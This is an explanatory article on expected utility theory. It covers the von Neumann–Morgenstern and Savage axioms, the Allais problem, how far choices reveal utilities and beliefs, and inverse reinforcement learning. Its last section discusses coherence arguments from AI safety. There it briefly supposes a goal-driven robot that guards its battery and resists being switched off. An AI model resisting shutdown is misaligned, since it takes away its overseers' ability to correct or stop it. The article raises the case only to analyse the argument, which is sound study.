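# Can expected utility describe what people really prefer?

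## What does it mean to say that a person maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics, and many philosophers treat it as an account of what makes preferences rational. According to the theory, a person assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and prefers the option with the highest total, or at least has preferences that look as if they were formed this way. These two descriptions differ in where the numbers come from, and the difference is important.

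Some vocabulary first. An *outcome* is what a person ends up with after a choice, described as finely as the theory in use allows. A *lottery* is an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities. It need not involve tickets or prizes, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome of probability 1. A *utility function*, u, assigns a number to each outcome in a way that represents the person's preferences. If a lottery L yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on up to Oₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its *expected utility* is

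EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Life on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so someone who maximises expected utility chooses the boat. If the chance of seaworthiness were 40%, the boat's expected utility would be 92, and they would stay at home. The calculation is easy, but it is much less clear what makes it true that life on a seaworthy boat has utility 200 for somebody.

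The oldest answer was that a person maximises their average payout in money. Blaise Pascal valued gambles this way in 1654, when he wrote to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Nicolas Bernoulli later described a problem for this rule, now known as the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with every tails. The average payout is ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 without end, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, gives a more everyday example. Most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, which has the same average payout, and they do not seem irrational for it.

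Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer. Bernoulli used the logarithm of total wealth. Under that formula, someone who owned nothing else would value the St. Petersburg game at exactly $4. But the formula is the same for everybody, and it applies only to money, not to outcomes like a year on a boat. The natural fix is to give each person their own utility function, covering outcomes of any kind. That function then has to be found, and as Buchak points out, it is not clear that people can determine their own precise utilities by introspection.

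### Measuring a utility with a gamble

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that there was any fact about how much more a person prefers one thing to another. They argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only the order of their preferences. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

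If utilities show only the order of a person's preferences, expected utility is useless for comparing gambles, because the averages depend on which numbers one happens to pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a simple example. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

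Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, solved this problem in 1926 by looking at how people choose when they are uncertain what they will get. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in a book on game theory written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can arbitrarily assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the person a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. They will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and Bangkok if p is close to 0, and at some value in between they will be indifferent. If that value is ¾, the gamble's expected utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, and since the person ranks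 Bangkok level with the gamble, Bangkok's utility is also ¾. Someone who was indifferent at p = 1/10 would evidently think Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam.

The method can also assign utilities to outcomes better than the original best or worse than the original worst. If the person is indifferent between Cardiff for sure and an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, then half of Dublin's utility must equal 1, because Cardiff's utility is 1 and Amsterdam's is 0. Dublin's utility is therefore 2. By the same reasoning, a place worse than Amsterdam gets a negative number.

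On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Temperature scales work the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, while comparisons between *differences* in temperature hold on both scales. In general, if u represents a person's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, because this rescaling never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility.

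### The axioms and the theorem

All this assumes that the person ranks gambles by their expected utility, the idea Pareto's argument had put in doubt. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that measuring a hidden quantity always requires an assumption about how it relates to things we can observe. That is fair, but the reply works only if the assumption could turn out to be false. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what must be true of a person's preferences for the method to succeed, and they stated these conditions without mentioning utilities.

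A ≽ B means that the person likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that they strictly prefer A, and A ∼ B that they are indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries. There are four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. That is, the person prefers one of the two options or is indifferent between them. Thoma doubts that people's preferences are complete. Someone who has lived in Germany all their life may have no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming because the question has never come up, which is different from finding them equally good. Many theorists therefore require only that a person *could* fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms. Several utility functions that are not just rescalings of each other may then fit the same person.

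*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The usual defence is the "money pump". Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they are willing to swap it for B, and then B for C. They will then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves them with what they started with, minus the payment.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. This guarantees that we can find a utility for Bangkok. Some people object that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

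*Independence* requires that, for any lottery C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. In other words, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers. In Thoma's example, somebody prefers a game with a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer to one with a 20% chance of a pint. Learning that they may not get to play at all tonight should not change that preference. The thought behind the axiom is that only one of a lottery's possible results happens. Nobody gets both a pitcher of beer and an evening without a game, so neither can improve or spoil the other in the way that coffee and milk can improve each other in a cup.

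Another background assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets is equivalent to the simple lottery that gives the same final outcomes with the same overall probabilities. Some authors list this as a fifth axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). They also proved that u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call this kind of result a *representation theorem*. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) gives a formal version written for a computer to check.

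The core of the proof uses the same reasoning as the holiday example. Continuity implies that for every outcome, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person likes exactly as much. The outcome's utility is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the ranking. For instance, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff becomes an even chance of either "Cardiff with probability ¾, otherwise Amsterdam" or Cardiff for sure. This gives a ⅞ chance of Cardiff and a ⅛ chance of Amsterdam. The original lottery's expected utility is also ⅞, since ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = ⅞. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. Independence also ensures that the person prefers a higher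 chance of the best outcome, so they rank lotteries by expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In ordinary life they mostly are not, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926, without a full proof. Savage's example is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into an omelette. Whether the egg is good or rotten is the *state* of the world, and an *act* is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. If the cook would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if it is rotten, Savage takes this to mean that the cook thinks "good" more likely. Given axioms that include the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, the cook's preferences determine exactly one probability function P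 and a utility function u that is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The cook prefers acts with a higher sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(outcome of the act in s). But the assumptions are strong. The cook must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a ruined omelette whether or not the egg is good.

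### Why nobody has to calculate

None of these theorems implies that people multiply utilities by probabilities. A shopper who has never heard of probability may have preferences that obey all four axioms, and an expected utility function then represents those preferences. In the holiday example, the figure of ¾ was a record of attitudes the person already had. Someone who thinks utilities are only such records cannot also say that the person is indifferent *because* the utilities are equal.

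Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction "maximise expected utility". It may mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", or "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". The philosophers whom Buchak and Thoma call constructivists hold that preferences define utility. If so, Thoma explains, a person who obeys the axioms need only act on the preferences they already have, and a person who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise. That leaves only Buchak's second reading, which amounts to "obey the axioms". This is why James Dreier, who coined the name constructivism in 1996, reads the theory as advice to attend to its axioms. Ramsey had made a comparable move about probability in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, where he gave up the earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them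 as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Realists about utility disagree. For them utility is something in the mind, usually the strength of a desire, and a person can have desires of definite strengths and still fail to act on them properly. "Maximise" is then an instruction that a person can follow or fail to follow, but the representation theorems do less to support it. They show that an expected utility function can describe a consistent person. Other descriptions may fit as well, and a further argument is needed to show that the numbers in this one measure the person's desires. Thoma reports an argument by Richard Pettigrew that doesn't rely on the axioms. If utility covers everything a person cares about, they should be guided by their best estimate of how much of it each option will bring. The best estimate of an unknown quantity is its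 probability-weighted average, since for any other weighted sum there is an average that lies closer to the truth however things turn out. Realists can accept this argument, but constructivists can't, because they don't think utility is an independent quantity that a person could estimate.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known apparent violation of the axioms in 1953. It involves two choices. In the first, option 1A is $1 million for certain, and option 1B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option 2A is an 11% chance of $1 million, and option 2B is a 10% chance of $5 million. Both of these options otherwise pay nothing.

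Many people choose 1A and 2B. 1A is certain to make them rich, and a chance at more doesn't seem worth a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the bigger prize.

No utility function for money fits that pair of choices. If the person prefers 1A to 1B and maximises expected utility, then

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0).

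Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0).

If the person also prefers 2B to 2A, then

0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides gives

0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) > 0.11·u($1m).

This reverses the earlier inequality. If $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, choosing 1A requires $1 million to have a utility above 10/11, while choosing 2B requires a utility below 10/11. The derivation holds for any utilities, so even a strong dislike of risk or an unusual attitude to money cannot reconcile the two choices with expected utility.

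The culprit is independence, as one can see by imagining a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 bring the same prize whichever option the person takes, so the independence axiom makes them irrelevant. On the remaining tickets, 1A is identical to 2A, and 1B to 2B. Anyone who obeys the axiom and prefers 1A to 1B must therefore also prefer 2A to 2B.

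Savage himself first chose 1A and 2B, but came to think that one of these choices had been a mistake. Those who side with him say that reasons for choosing between two options can only come from the cases in which the options differ. Buchak, the best-known philosopher on the other side, argues that a rational person may also care about features of an option as a whole, such as certainty, which do not belong to any single ticket. The derivation also depends on counting "nothing" as the same outcome in 1B and in 2B. Someone who would bitterly regret missing a certain million might well deny that.

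### Prediction, interpretation and rationality

How much the Allais problem matters depends on what one wants the theory for. Economists and psychologists often want to predict what people will do. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, for example, a household with $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing half of it would pay up to about $6,700 for full insurance, although its average loss is $5,000. This helps to explain how insurers can charge more than they expect to pay out and still find customers. When the aim is prediction, the Allais choices are a case the theory gets wrong. Researchers who care mainly about prediction have, in Buchak's account, largely given up expected utility for other rules, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979.

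A theory of what is rational could be correct despite the same evidence, because people may often be irrational. But a good argument that there is nothing wrong with choosing 1A and 2B would count against it. Thoma also distinguishes judging a decision from guiding one. The theory might be the right standard for judging decisions but a poor guide to making them, if people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb.

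Philosophers in the tradition of Ramsey, Donald Davidson and David Lewis also use the theory to work out what someone believes and wants from what they do. Their method assumes that people maximise expected utility, which is awkward because many ordinary people violate the axioms and would then be unintelligible. Buchak's solution is to find the nearest set of preferences that obeys the axioms and treat the remainder as slips. Someone who nearly always takes an umbrella when rain is likely, but once leaves it at home under a black sky, still counts as someone who would rather carry an umbrella than get wet.

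Unlike in the umbrella example, it is not obvious which choice was the slip when someone picks 1A and 2B. Changing either choice would restore consistency, but changing 2B implies that the utility of $1 million is above 10/11, while changing 1A implies that it is below. Buchak suggests that the interpreter might go by what the person says, or by what they would endorse when clear-headed, both of which require evidence beyond the two choices.

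## How much of a utility function do choices reveal?

No utility function fits a person who picks 1A and 2B in the Allais problem, but too many fit a person who obeys every axiom. The number depends on which choices an observer sees and what the observer assumes about everything else.

Choices that involve no risk reveal the least about a utility function. As Pareto saw, they show only the order of a person's preferences, so utility measured this way is only *ordinal*. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, an observer can't tell whether they care more about getting tea instead of coffee or coffee instead of milk. Adding more drinks doesn't help, because the choices still show only the order.

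A full set of choices between lotteries reveals much more. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it determines the utility function except for its zero and unit. Utility then has an *interval* scale, so the observer can compare the sizes of the two steps. But nothing connects one person's unit to another's, so the observer can't tell whether tea matters more to one person than to their neighbour.

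### What a finite number of choices leaves open

Nobody has seen all of a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose an observer sets u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1 and has seen two choices. The person preferred £50 for certain to a 50% chance of £100, which has an expected utility of 0.5, so u(£50) is above 0.5. The person also preferred a 70% chance of £100 to £50 for certain, so u(£50) is below 0.7. Every value between 0.5 and 0.7 fits both choices. If u(£50) is 0.51, the person values money almost in proportion to its amount, but if it is 0.69, they have a marked dislike of risk.

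If a third question shows that the person prefers the sure £50 to a 60% chance of £100, the interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7. Each further question aimed at the middle halves it again, and ten such questions in all would cut the original interval to a width of about 0.0002. But some interval always remains. To get a single number, the observer would have to find the point where the person is exactly indifferent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that choices arguably can't show this, because an indifferent person still takes one option or the other.

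These questions all concern £50, so they show only that the utility of £20 is between 0 and 0.7, assuming that the person prefers more money to less. To narrow that range without asking more questions, the observer has to assume something about the shape of the utility function. If each extra pound is worth no more than the one before, u(£20) must be between 0.2 and 0.52. If utility is also a power of the amount, so that u(£x) = (x/100)ᵃ, the two choices imply that a is between about 0.51 and 1, and u(£20) is between 0.2 and 0.44. This last narrowing comes entirely from the assumed formula, since the person made no further choices.

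*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of expected utility that uses a finite record of choices and works even when the probabilities are unknown. Someone buys securities, each of which pays one unit of money in one state of the world and nothing in the others, and an observer records the prices and purchases on several occasions. The records pass exactly when some assignment of probabilities, together with some utility function in which each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before, would make every purchase the best available. Savage's axioms can't be tested directly on these records, because they concern preferences over all acts. Passing shows only that at least one pair of probabilities and utilities fits the purchases, and usually many similar pairs will also fit.

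Some of the missing questions are also hard to ask. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble that brings peace in Syria with probability ¼ and the ability to play the piano with probability ¾. Anyone who really thought they faced this choice would have very different beliefs about the world, so their answer may not reveal the present attitudes the observer wanted to measure.

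### Is rain unlikely, or is money worth less in the rain?

When the probabilities are the person's own, choices also can't separate how likely they think an event is from how much they would value a prize if it happened, however many bets we ask about. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains tomorrow and winning £10 if it doesn't. They may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value £10 equally in either weather. Or they may give rain a probability of 0.8 and value £10 only a quarter as much on a wet day, say because they would spend it at an outdoor pool. In the second case, if £10 on a dry day has a utility of 1, the bet on rain has an expected utility of 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 and the bet on dry weather has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so they are still indifferent.

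The philosopher Jean Baccelli sets out the general problem in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Let p be the probability of a state and q any other number we might put in its place, with neither equal to 0. Then

p × u(x) = q × (p/q) × u(x).

If the observer replaces each state's probability p with q and multiplies the utility of every outcome in that state by p/q, each act keeps the same expected utility, so every choice between acts stays the same. In the rain example, the multipliers are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for rain and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for dry weather, which is four times as large. The observer could even give everyone the same probabilities and attribute all the differences in their betting to their values.

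Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pressed this point in 1990, and Baccelli adapts an example of theirs about currencies. Suppose a pound will be worth $2 if a certain candidate wins an election and $1 if the candidate loses, and someone is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 on a win and one that pays £10 on a loss. If we assume that a pound is equally valuable to them either way, they think a win has probability ½. In dollars, the first bet pays $20 and the second pays $10. If we instead assume that a dollar is equally valuable to them either way, and that $20 is twice as good as $10, which is reasonable for such small sums, they think a win has probability ⅓. The probability we infer from their choices therefore depends on which currency we assume is equally valuable to them either way.

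Savage's theorem is correct that a person's preferences determine exactly one probability function, but only among descriptions in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. Some of Savage's axioms restrict how values may vary between states. Someone who prefers one prize to another must prefer it in every state they consider possible, which excludes a person who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain but prefers the ice cream in sunshine. Which of two events they would rather bet on must also not depend on the size of the prize. Someone for whom all money is worth a quarter as much in the rain meets both requirements. To exclude this person, we must also assume *state-independent utility*, which no pattern of choices between acts can confirm. The economist Edi Karni calls this assumption a convention. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that Savage's probabilities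 therefore give Bayesian statistics no foundation in behaviour.

Unlike the choice of a zero or a unit, the convention can affect predictions about later choices. Suppose a forecaster whom the person trusts completely announces a 70% chance of rain. If the person began at 0.5 and values money equally in all weathers, they will now bet on rain at even odds. If they began at 0.8 and value money a quarter as much in rain as in dry weather, the forecast lowers their probability of rain, and they will bet on dry weather, because 0.7 × ¼ = 0.175 is less than 0.3. No bet offered before the forecast could have shown which case was true.

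Even a probability of zero can be reinterpreted. Someone who ignores what a contract pays after their death may be certain of outliving it, or may not care about money they won't be there to spend. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, observes that this problem leaves choices revealing less about beliefs than about desires. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change how the differences between them compare. Whichever description is right, the observer knows whether the step from £10 to £20 on a wet day matters more to the person than the step from £20 to £30 on a wet day. But the observer can't tell how large wet-day steps are relative to dry-day steps. This is a real loss if we want to know how much the person cares about different things, though a fairly small one if we only want the shape of their utility for money.

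The same problem arises outside Savage's theory. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) considers a theory in which the utility of a decision may also depend on what the alternatives would have led to. When people compare options only within a single state, their preferences again fit any probabilities and utilities with the right products. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a statistical study with an application to language models, found a similar problem in practice. Choices under uncertainty determined the expected utilities of options quite precisely but gave little information about which part came from beliefs and which from utilities, even when the zero and unit of the utility scale were fixed.

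### Attempts to separate the two

Ramsey's method seems to avoid all this. He starts from a proposition the person doesn't care about, for example that the number of stars is even. One bet gives the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and another bet swaps the prizes. If the person is indifferent between the bets, Ramsey gives the proposition a probability of ½ and measures everything else from there. That is very plausible for the stars, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same whether the proposition is true or false. Baccelli argues that the indifference by itself also fits a probability of ⅓, if prizes are worth twice as much when the proposition is true.

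Choices can reveal more when a person can influence what happens. Suppose an employee's effort makes success 50% likely under one contract and 90% likely under another. To describe the 50% chance as 80% instead, an observer has to multiply the probability of success by 1.6 and that of failure by 0.4. Applied to the second contract, the same factors give 1.44 and 0.04. These add up to 1.48, so they can't be probabilities, and the observer has to drop the alternative description. Baccelli proves that only one description remains if the probabilities a person can bring about vary enough. The proof assumes that the extra effort is no burden to the employee, or always the same burden, and that the contract doesn't otherwise affect how much the employee values a result. Both assumptions are doubtful for actual employees.

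The same reasoning applies to some people who violate expected utility by judging each option according to the least favourable of several probabilities they take seriously. They too use different probabilities for different options, so under Baccelli's assumptions an observer can sometimes recover their beliefs completely. But an observer can't do this from bets alone for someone who maximises expected utility and has no influence on events.

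Other proposals use new kinds of observation. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that how often people choose each option can separate their beliefs from their values, if the observer sees these frequencies under two amounts of information, one strictly greater than the other. This might reveal whether a doctor recommends surgery because a disease seems likely or because missing it would be terrible. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adds a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the first is settled. If the first event is rain, the second might be a barometer reading. When bets on the barometer pay only if it rains, every payout comes on a wet day, so any special value of money on wet days doesn't affect the choice between them. These choices reveal the person's beliefs about the barometer given rain, and bets that pay only in dry weather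 reveal their beliefs about it given dry weather. Tsakas proves that the probability the person gives to rain can be calculated from these conditional beliefs.

One could also ask people to rank lotteries over weather and money together, such as a 30% chance of "rain and £10". *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves that these rankings, combined with ordinary preferences over acts, determine the probabilities of the states that matter to the person. But nobody can offer a real lottery over the weather, so we can't observe these rankings in people's choices. Baccelli (2015) concludes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that a complete solution along these lines needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

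### Sequences of actions

Many choices also change what a person can do next. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced to machine learning the problem of working out someone's aims from a sequence of such choices, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been studying a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. In these models, a person in a given situation, or *state*, takes an action, receives a *reward* (the utility of that moment) and moves to a new state with some probability. They maximise the expected sum of their rewards, and a *discount factor* below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

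Even if an observer knows exactly what a person does in every state and how each action affects what comes next, many different rewards fit that behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit, and suggested picking one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. That is a sensible way to choose, but it gives no special reason to think that the person has those rewards.

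Nontrivial rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a student decides for each course whether to study, and values a reward at the end of term at 80% of the same reward now. The student might enjoy studying, valuing it at 2, and not care about the end-of-term exam. Or the student might dislike studying, valuing it at −2, but value passing the exam, which requires studying, at 5. Studying is then worth −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2 in total, the same as in the first case. If not studying is worth 0 in both cases, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour.

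The example is a case of *reward shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Reward shaping assigns any number h(s) to each state s and adds β·h(s′) − h(s) to the reward whenever the person moves from s to s′, where β is the discount factor. After discounting, the term added on entering a state cancels the term subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole sequence only −h of the starting state remains. That is the same for every plan, so the best plan stays the best. In the student's case, h is −5 for having studied and 0 otherwise.

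A student who always takes the better option shows only that studying has some advantage, which could be 2 or 200. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore look at people whose choices vary, and who take an option more often the better it is. With two options the rule is

log(share of courses studied for ÷ share not studied for) = advantage of studying ÷ λ,

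where log is the natural logarithm and λ measures how variable the choices are. If λ is 1, a student who studies for 88% of courses has an advantage of 2. The variation need not be error. Under the economists' interpretation the student picks the best option every time, but is also moved by things the observer can't see, such as a headache. Rawat and Rust show that the same formula follows if these hidden influences have a particular statistical distribution.

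Even so, one environment is not enough to identify the rewards. With ten states and three actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find but only twenty independent choice frequencies, because the three frequencies in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers free. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever long-run value the observer assigns to each state, some set of rewards will fit the choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data of the same kind doesn't change this, but it also gives a condition under which rewards that depend only on the state are fixed up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result to much more general sets of states and actions. In a fixed environment, the only freedom left is shaping, plus the rewards of situations the person never gets into.

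Changing the environment or the discount factor can distinguish the two students. If the university cancels the exam, a student who enjoys studying will carry on as before, while one who was working for the exam will study for only about 12% of courses. With a discount factor of 0.3, studying is still worth 2 to the first student but −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 to the second. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if λ is known and the rewards stay the same, behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that doubling both the rewards and λ leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so the unit is still arbitrary. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had earlier found that, for people who always take the best option, behaviour in several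 well-chosen environments can determine the rewards up to a zero and a unit, if the rewards depend only on the state.

Economists often have data from only one environment, so they assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state, which lets them calculate the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". An observer who assumes the exam is worth nothing will conclude that the student loves studying. That model will fit the student's choices perfectly while there is an exam, but will wrongly predict that the student would keep studying if it were cancelled. Some predictions are correct even if the assumption is wrong. For example, if the university pays students a bonus worth 1 for not studying, the advantage of studying falls from 2 to 1 under both descriptions of the student.

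Sometimes the assumption is easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants only to win the game. Given that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can use a player's choice of where to serve to infer how likely the player thinks each direction is to win. They have no comparably safe assumption about what people want from a career or a marriage.

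### More data or different data

More answers of the same kind would narrow the interval around u(£50) and fill in u(£20), since those gaps come only from questions nobody had asked. They would not settle the rain example, where a complete list of the person's bets fits both descriptions, or show why the student was studying, however many courses the student took. Settling those cases takes a different sort of observation, like the cancelled exam or the trusted forecast, and an assumption that the person wanted the same things before and after the change. An observer who lets utilities shift with circumstances, or attach to whole histories of events, can fit the new behaviour with a new function and still be unable to tell which description is right. No observation would fix the zero and the unit, but leaving them open loses no information about the person's preferences.

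## Can every pattern of behaviour be described as maximising some utility?

An observer who can refit the utility function like this can describe anything as maximising utility, even a rock. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering the argument that a very capable AI would have to obey the axioms, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal in a dangerous way. The last step fails if everything maximises expected utility, including things that pursue no goal.

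### A utility function for a rock

Call everything that has happened to an agent so far, including everything it has done, its *history*, h. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. For any policy whatever, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. Over ten steps it scores 10, while an agent that departs from the policy once and then returns to it scores 9. Chance doesn't affect these scores, because each 1 depends on the agent's action, not on what happens next. So the policy maximises expected utility, and the same proof works for any policy.

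The formula needs a small change when an agent's actions affect how long it runs. For example, a robot might switch itself off at the tenth step but run for ever if it missed that step. It would lose 1 unit of utility by staying on at step ten, then gain 1 at every later step, so switching off would no longer be the best plan. Setting the utility of everything after the agent's first departure from the described behaviour to 0 fixes this.

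A rock's policy is to lie still after every history, and the function gives 1 to lying still. Shah's own example is a robot that just twitches, which we can picture as a random number generator driving some motors. Nothing in the robot calculates utilities or aims at anything, but we can write down each twitch it makes and give it a 1. If the robot breaks down, we give a 1 to breaking down at that point. A robot that *wanted* to twitch as much as possible would look after its battery and might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The merely twitching robot gets a perfect score without doing either.

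### How many functions fit?

Shah's function is one of very many utility functions that fit the same behaviour. The crudest is a constant function, which gives every history the same utility and so permits any behaviour, like the reward of zero in the last section. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) mentions another kind, which ranks the history that actually occurred above all others. There are many functions of this kind because they can rank the other histories in any order.

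If an agent makes three yes-or-no choices in a row, for instance, there are eight possible histories and 28 pairs of histories to compare. Every utility function that peaks at the actual history ranks it above the other seven, which settles seven of the comparisons. But these functions can rank the other seven histories in any of 5,040 orders, even without ties, so the order within each of the remaining 21 pairs depends on which function is chosen.

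Knowing the whole policy, including what the agent would have done after choices it never made, still leaves many of its preferences unknown. Similarly, a knockout tournament identifies the champion but not the second-best player, who may have lost to the champion in the first round. If the agent has strict preferences over the eight histories and at each step heads for the best one still within reach, its policy settles 12 of the 28 pairwise comparisons and leaves 16 open. Even this result depends on assuming strict preferences, which rules out a constant utility function. A constant function would also fit the policy, but it ranks no history above another.

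### The fruit trader

Circular trades look like the clearest case of behaviour that no utility function could fit. On Monday a trader who owns an apple pays a dollar to swap it for an orange. On Tuesday they pay a dollar to swap the orange for a pear, and on Wednesday they pay a dollar to swap the pear for an apple. They now have an apple again, but three dollars less.

If the outcomes are simply fruits, and we measure utility in dollars, each swap tells us that the new fruit is worth at least 1 more than the old one:

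u(orange) ≥ u(apple) + 1

u(pear) ≥ u(orange) + 1

u(apple) ≥ u(pear) + 1

Adding the three lines and cancelling the fruits gives 0 ≥ 3, so no function fits. This is the money pump again.

Now suppose the value of each fruit depends on the day. An orange is worth 2 on Monday, a pear 2 on Tuesday and an apple 2 on Wednesday, and every other combination of fruit and day is worth 0. The trader who makes all three swaps gets 6 from the fruit and pays $3, for a total of 3. Keeping the apple throughout would have given 2, stopping after the first swap 1, and stopping after the second 2, so making all three trades was the best available plan.

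People sometimes pay to end up back where they started and still get what they wanted. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The traveller has less money at the end, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they got the holiday they paid for.

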